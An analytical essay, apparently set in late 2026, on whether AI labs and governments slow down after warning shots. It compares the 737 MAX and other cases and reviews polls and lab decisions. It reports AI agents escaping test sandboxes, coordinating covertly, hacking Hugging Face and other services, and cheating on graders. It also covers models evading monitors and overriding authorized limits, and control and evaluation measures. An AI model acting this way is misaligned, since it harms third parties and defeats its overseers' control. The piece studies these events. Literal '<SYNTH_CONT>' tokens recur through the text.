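In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put bigger engines on the 737 instead, which it could do sooner.

The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals and promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need expensive simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees.

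On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. Boeing and the FAA knew within days that the software was involved. They sent pilots instructions for dealing with it, and Boeing started work on a correction. The planes kept flying even after an FAA analysis in December estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault.

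On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union a day later. The United States followed on 13 March, after most other large countries, and kept the plane grounded for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once, the FAA required simulator training, and Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers.

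Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of self-regulation giving way to competitive pressure. That description fits how Boeing designed the plane. The months between the two crashes are more relevant to warning shots, because the first crash had already revealed the fault. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to treat the fault as something pilots could manage. Regulators outside the United States had less reason to protect the company, and they could close their airspace to the plane without anyone's permission.

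The MCAS fix has worked, but Boeing's wider changes were less thorough. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, and the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build. Airbus never had to slow down, and in 2019 it delivered 863 airliners to Boeing's 380.

### Whether danger makes people rally

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, was asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025 how likely AI was to destroy civilization. He said that the "underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). If the danger is high, he expected that "at some point, all of humanity is aligned" in preventing the worst. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk.

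*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that governments would respond to an AI disaster because the public would have a company to blame, whereas a pandemic usually looks like a natural event. The essay disputes the view that governments would ignore an AI disaster as they had ignored the risk of another pandemic after COVID. It adds that Google and Facebook were already unpopular and that politicians would compete to condemn whichever company was responsible.

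Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect alarms about AI to prompt much less caution. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion piece to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that the warnings will probably be ambiguous. AI systems will try to escape control a little more competently each time, and each attempt will seem like old news. A clear disaster would have to come from an AI too weak to kill everyone, so people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a biological weapon, a lab could say that smarter models would have spotted the trick.

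Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that people respond well to shocks. They point out that COVID did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to do that and seized the opportunity. Soares and Yudkowsky concede that a minor AI disaster might likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for such a ban.

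The gene-splicing case is the best support for Pichai's view. Scientists acted before anybody was hurt and eased the limits as the danger seemed smaller, so their caution adjusted to the risk as they saw it. The Soviet programme is the clearest evidence against his view. The Soviet military found germs more attractive once it knew how deadly they could be, and distrust of the Americans made the programme harder to stop. Pichai assumes that a greater danger gives everyone the same interest, but a dangerous technology can also be powerful, which makes some people want it more.

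His optimism could also undermine itself if each group relies on another to prevent harm. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky report meeting policymakers who think the companies have AI under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. Similarly, with the MAX, the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers to judge the software, and Boeing relied on pilots to cope if it failed.

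The essay's point about blame fits Three Mile Island well and the MAX less well. Everyone knew which company had built the MAX, but regulators grounded one type of aircraft and left the rest of the industry alone. An AI disaster might similarly lead a government to withdraw one model while other labs continue their work. Commenters on the essay add that the United States could make its own reactors safer whatever other countries did, but dangerous AI research could move abroad or continue in secret. One commenter points out that public anger limited civilian nuclear power much more than it limited nuclear weapons.

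The four cases differ most in what people could do once they were alarmed:

| Case | Who could enforce caution | Could outsiders see a breach? | What caution cost against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | The NIH, by withholding grants | Sometimes, through rumours and published results | Perhaps a discovery or a patent |
| Biological weapons | Nobody, against a country with a veto | Rarely | Little, for a nuclear power that believed its rival had stopped |
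| Nuclear power | The regulator, through licences | Yes, through inspections | Little, for a local monopoly |
| 737 MAX | Each country, by closing its airspace | Yes, since airliners can't fly unnoticed | Sales to Airbus |

Enforcement mattered most in the 737 MAX case. Boeing had more to lose by stopping than any of the biologists or power companies did, and it stopped only when regulators forced it to. American regulators already had powers they could use on the day of the Three Mile Island accident, whereas no inspectorate was in place to investigate Sverdlovsk. Soares and Yudkowsky are right that preparation matters, but the cases give less support to their pessimism about how people respond.

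Another difference is that caution about AI could end before the underlying fault is fixed. Engineers found and corrected the faults in the MAX, which gave regulators a good reason to let it fly again. Soares and Yudkowsky describe a similar repair after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and went on to succeed in six of seven attempts to land on the moon. In their view, an AI lab can't trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. A government might then lift its restrictions even though nobody had found the cause.

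### How famous cases mislead

Both sides choose examples that suit them. People who expect a strong response to an AI disaster cite Three Mile Island, and those who expect a weak one cite COVID. Both examples are real, but people remember them partly because the responses were so striking.

Alarms that led to nothing are easier to forget. If 100 accidents alarm experts and 10 lead to lasting caution, people who remember those 10 and only 10 of the others will think that alarms work half of the time, when the true figure is one in 10. Davis-Besse is one of the forgotten alarms. Anyone who counts Three Mile Island as an alarm that worked should also count Davis-Besse and the Lion Air crash as alarms that failed.

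Secrecy adds to the problem. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk happened five days after the accident at Three Mile Island and killed far more people. Reporters from around the world covered Three Mile Island, while the Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for 13 years. If developers can conceal AI accidents, outsiders will hear disproportionately about those in more open companies and countries, and the caution that follows may be concentrated there too.

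The lesson also depends on when the account ends. By 1976 scientists had accepted strict limits on gene splicing, but by 1981 they had removed most of them. The Biological Weapons Convention looked like a triumph of restraint in 1975, but less so later. Regulation of the MAX looked like a failure in early 2019, a success by the end of 2020, and less successful after the panel blew out.

These four cases are famous too, so they can suggest why alarms succeed or fail but can't show how often. Measuring that would require a list of alarms compiled before anyone knew their outcomes. Aviation comes closest to having one, because since 1976 American pilots have been able to send NASA confidential reports of near misses, including those nobody else would have heard about.

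## What the public, experts and AI staff say

In 2026, about two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. AI researchers are more divided about the best pace, though many who study the automation of AI research consider it one of the field's most urgent dangers. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow it down but didn't promise to slow down themselves.

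### How fast is too fast

The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults on 17–23 February 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in early May, 71% said "too fast" (YouGov, 2026), and 65% did when YouGov asked again three weeks later (YouGov, 2026).

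The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, after Dario Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no opinion.

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, of those with an opinion |
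|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The apparent fall in May probably came from the answer options, since the first YouGov poll seems not to have offered an "unsure" option. The AP-NORC figures show no sign that the September warnings made people more worried, although AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States and Pew asked about AI in general.

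Reuters and Ipsos provide a better comparison over time. In their poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports about the same share in August 2025. OpenAI's agents carried out their cyberattack between the two polls. The attack may still have made worried people more worried, which this question wouldn't detect.

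### Whether people mean it

YouGov, polling for Yahoo on 23–27 October 2025, asked 1,770 adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future" (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Of these adults, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and 63% thought AI would probably become so advanced that humans could no longer control it.

Taken literally, the survey answers mean that more than half of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. But in the question just before, only 47% said that AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so at least 6% of the sample must have thought AI was likely to destroy humanity without calling its effect mostly negative. Similarly, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and at least 24% expected both that and an AI too intellectually advanced to control.

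Many people were probably expressing general unease about AI rather than a settled forecast. The results for the predictions include no "not sure" answers, though 13% had been unsure about AI's effect on humanity. The question also had no time frame, and someone who expects a catastrophe in 300 years has little reason to want a slowdown now.

### When slowing down means falling behind

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted on 12–15 December 2025, that came close to making people choose between the two fears. About 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

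A Politico poll in September 2026 found much less agreement. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind. Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

The polls were nine months apart and sampled different groups, but the wording probably explains much of the difference in their results. Fox's careful option, as Balara describes it, didn't mention falling behind, so people could choose it without giving anything up.

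In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September 2026, most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The country could do both if it was far enough ahead, or if China slowed down too.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of US adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. It surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese labs were six to seven months behind. The public may be repeating the mistake of the missile gap, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Anyone who wants the United States to lead but believes China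 is ahead has a reason to want American labs to speed up.

However, people's wish for America to lead doesn't follow closely from their beliefs about who is ahead. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to think China was ahead (30% against 43%), but more likely to say that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important (54% against 34%). This fits Zilan Qian's impression from Washington that a bigger lead wouldn't make people feel safe. People's motives for wanting to lead are also unclear, since they might fear China or want the money and prestige.

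In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Respondents rated each goal separately, so these answers don't show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

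### Whether people would vote on it

Reuters describes AI as a significant campaign issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May 2026 in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

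A voter can call AI regulation urgent and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. To find out whether concern about AI decides how people vote, pollsters would have to ask them to rank AI against other issues, or to name the most important problem without giving them a list.

Even a voter who cares mainly about AI might not know which party to support. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Each party has little to lose by ignoring the issue until the other has a clear advantage on it.

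Much of the public's concern is also about jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers and 60% for illegal immigration. This fear is different from fear of rivals, accidents, misuse or loss of control. A government could respond to fear of unemployment with retraining or unemployment pay without changing the race to automate AI research.

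Chinese people appear to view AI much more favourably than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and people may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. People can also like AI products and still fear superintelligence. If the difference is real, though, the Chinese government faces less public pressure to slow down than the American government.

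### What researchers say

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees included seven researchers at frontier labs, four who had left such labs, and nine academics.

We can't infer from these 20 what share of the whole field is worried. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of them came from a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight from related conference workshops, and ten from professional contacts and referrals. Researchers who thought the idea was silly would probably be less likely to be found in these ways or to agree to an interview. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 61% to 91%.

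The researchers interviewed agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but disagreed about when this might happen and what to do about it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier labs. The interviewees were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response if a developer crosses them. Almost all favoured making companies disclose more. Their most common worries were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up its own development out of public view.

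Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use, as Anthropic did with the models behind its acceleration in 2026. They mostly gave commercial reasons. In 12 interviews, researchers said that a lab would want to preserve its competitive advantage, and in ten that it would want to save scarce computing power for its own research. Only six mentioned security or the spread of dangerous capabilities, so a lab that withholds a model is not necessarily doing so out of caution.

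Researchers in ten interviews argued that labs would have to release such models because they needed revenue and investment. A start-up founder said that "holding a model back is expensive" and that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, while labs have to raise another $20 billion every year.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a much larger survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, covering 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question was what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's long-term future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. AI researchers were thus much less convinced than the public that AI was moving too fast. They answered before agents could do much AI research, and this question didn't cover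 whether anyone would slow down.

### What AI staff asked for

The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the option of a slowdown to allow time for security measures and oversight, though they didn't ask for one to begin. Their concern is that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

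They say companies don't slow down alone because of competitive pressure, which both fear of rivals and hope of gain create. They add that countries are under the same pressure, and that the world lacks the means to pace everyone at once. Leo Gao of OpenAI put it more strongly in a personal comment, writing that the world was in a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

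John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help make it common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. Two competitors who both fear the technology may race because each thinks the other does not fear it, and a public list of signatories can correct that mistake. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

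The signatories include people with considerable power over the pace of research: Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They could slow some projects without waiting for a treaty, although they explain in the statement why they might not.

Much less is known about the employees who didn't sign. The signatories' names, employers and job titles are public, and the website has 100 personal comments. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers, thought the request too weak or never heard of it. The percentage of employees who signed wouldn't be meaningful, because Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't build frontier models. An anonymous survey of research staff at each lab would provide better evidence.

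### Telling the two fears apart

In 1974, Paul Berg and his colleagues postponed their own experiments when they asked other biologists to do the same. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* didn't commit anyone to postponing work. Some of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project are a closer comparison, since they agreed the work should stop but carried on.

Ordinary people's use of chatbots doesn't show much about their fears either. The share of American adults who said they used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though Pew also changed the question between the surveys. Most adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, so many of the new users presumably did too. They may still have been sincere, because one person giving up ChatGPT doesn't slow OpenAI down. A small lab could likewise argue that its leaving wouldn't slow the race.

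Two questions together would separate the motives better than any of these polls did:

| Should we slow down even if our rivals don't? | Should we slow down if we can check that our rivals are slowing too? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fear of the technology outweighs fear of rivals |
| No | Yes | Fear of the technology is present, but fear of rivals prevents action |
| No | No | Hope of gain, or little fear of the technology |

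Politico's question was close to the first of these. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* best fit the middle row, and the CBS results suggest that many Americans may belong there too. But someone in the middle row might also be reluctant to slow down alone because of the profits, so pollsters would need to ask people for their reasons.

AI employees' answers would be more informative if the question included a personal financial loss. Many of them own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them a lot of money. Researchers could ask whether they would support a six-month pause by their own lab if it halved the value of their shares, then repeat the question, assuming every other lab would pause too.

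## What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies sometimes chose safety over speed in 2026, and some of these choices were expensive, but no company dropped out of the race. OpenAI paused part of its training twice after its agents got out of controlled environments, and restarted within weeks each time. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, although no accident had forced it to. Neither company stopped selling its existing models, and Google released four new models in about five weeks that autumn.

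### A pledge dropped in February

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. A new version, which took effect on 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

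The new condition suggests fear of rivals. It is also hard to meet because, by Amodei's own account, the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic may have been admitting that it would never have kept the old pledge. But in early 2026, while it yielded to competitive pressure over speed, it was also resisting the Defense Department, a powerful customer, on safety grounds.

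### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to get online and leave each other messages. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release was responsible for most of the attack.

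The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while looking for help with the test. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but some kept going for days because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

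OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, so security staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests within days. The people leading that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI's monitoring system could have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

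In early July, the company's staff made an ordinary repair to a broken service and went back to work. The company's response after 20 July went further.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI quarantined the research model and stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for success at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models that the company intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. It restarted the large run on 28 August, more than five weeks after it traced the attack, according to its post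 *Path to Astra*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

Anthropic also had accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Elon Musk's xAI kept releasing models, including Grok 4.6 on 12 August, when OpenAI's largest run was still on hold.

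These pauses are weaker evidence of fear because the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A company that cared only about its property would have stopped to secure the cluster.

Some of the new precautions went beyond securing the cluster. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run those models, an expense that continued after training restarted.

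### Astra and the resignations

On 7 August OpenAI determined that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. It began rolling Astra out on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters at the press conference to "the AGI era" moments after the company admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its AI systems.

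OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, Axios reported, and released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. This let it restrict the model's most obviously dangerous use and earn money from its other uses. In October it told investors that growth had accelerated since Astra's launch, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

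The release is good evidence that the prospect of gain could outweigh stated fears about control. Fear of rivals could still have been a motive, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI labs were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so resigning cost him money. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, also quit, and told Reuters that at the current pace people couldn't spot problems fast enough to fix them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He stayed at the company, as almost all of Rotblat's colleagues had stayed on the Manhattan Project.

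The two resignations mainly attracted attention, since losing two people doesn't slow a large company much. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon left.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* partly in response to the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every lab to act as if the attack had happened to it.

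Amodei also explains in his essay why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if the labs used the time well.

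He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so, not that companies halt training. He also argues that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

He wants extra time because he fears the technology, but that is hard to reconcile with the limit he set out of fear of China. If Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimated, American labs can't safely take an extra year on his terms unless China also slows down or their lead grows. This may be why he combines pacing with measures against China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced chips, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorized distillation, or training one model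 on another's outputs.

### The replies

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk reposted the essay within an hour and wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed an hour and a half later and promised that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. By evening, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

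They agreed less than they appeared to. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might prevent some misuse, but it wouldn't slow the automation of AI research, because a lab could keep using its best models to build the next ones.

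Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, thought each lab should set its own pace. He argued that labs already have a strong incentive to prevent harm because they could be liable for it, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns. Liability works best for harms that a company can pay for, and much less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth or leave nobody to sue. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected a pause outright.

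Anthropic and Google both released new models after endorsing the essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, most recently on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases don't prove that the executives were insincere, since the companies had probably trained some of the models before September.

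### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and internal work in which those models used tools. It then had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

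OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause. It now trains its frontier models without any internet access, so they practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company considers this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research and monitoring.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in a separate review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than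 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits people had authorized in internal tests. IT Brief UK describes the same kind of fault in an internal OpenAI model that was told to report some results only in the company's Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

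Shelving a finished model costs more than a short delay in training, because the company has already paid for most of the work. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve its model. Businesses might not want an agent that ignores its instructions, and OpenAI could have lost customers after another break-in.

### Letting outsiders in

In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on those terms and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

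OpenAI took longer and promised less access. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

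On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

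In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the terms as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

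Evaluators could eventually make a common rule easier to enforce. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in labs may achieve little if their findings barely affect development decisions. The agreements so far mostly cover what evaluators can see and publish, so a lab could let them in without slowing down.

### The money in the same months

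Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock listing before Amodei published his essay. It sold shares on 18 November for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most on record for a stock market debut, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier.

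Altman said in September that OpenAI, by contrast, wouldn't list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private. The delay wasn't much of a sacrifice, since the company was still trying to raise $30 billion from private investors. Two people told Reuters that in October it was hurrying to secure their commitments before Anthropic's listing. The Paypers puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion that month, while Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September.

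Spending on computing has also made it harder to slow down. After the first quarter, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* explains that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and will have to make many of those payments even if demand falls short. Jagran Josh's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026) puts the total at about $900.9 billion, or 11 years of revenue at October's rate. A company with commitments this large can survive a six-week delay much more easily than a two-year one.

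Anthropic's seven founders kept just over half of the votes, so outside investors can't force them to speed up. The founders also own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, which gives them their own reason to care about its growth.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could threaten humanity and that progress might outpace its safety measures. It also warned that competitors could gain an edge by developing models faster, according to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are less informative than the company's decisions.

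### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, 11 days after the shares started trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

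The six-week delay will cost Anthropic money, but less than its revenue might suggest, because it can keep selling its current models. If the next model would add $20 billion a year to revenue, selling it six weeks late would cost about $2.3 billion, or more if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime.

Pausing releases is harder to interpret. Anthropic gives up sales, but competitors can't learn from the new models, and Anthropic can still use them in its own research.

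Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei wants Congress to require all labs to wait 60 to 90 days.

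Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous levels of capability are six generations of models away, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

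Even 84 days overstates the delay, because researchers can use the previous model while they wait. If a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait delays research by a little over two days, because the lab could have done the same work in just under 12 days with the new model. If the new model would double the speed of research, each 14-day wait causes a one-week delay. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would delay research by 15 to 45 days per model.

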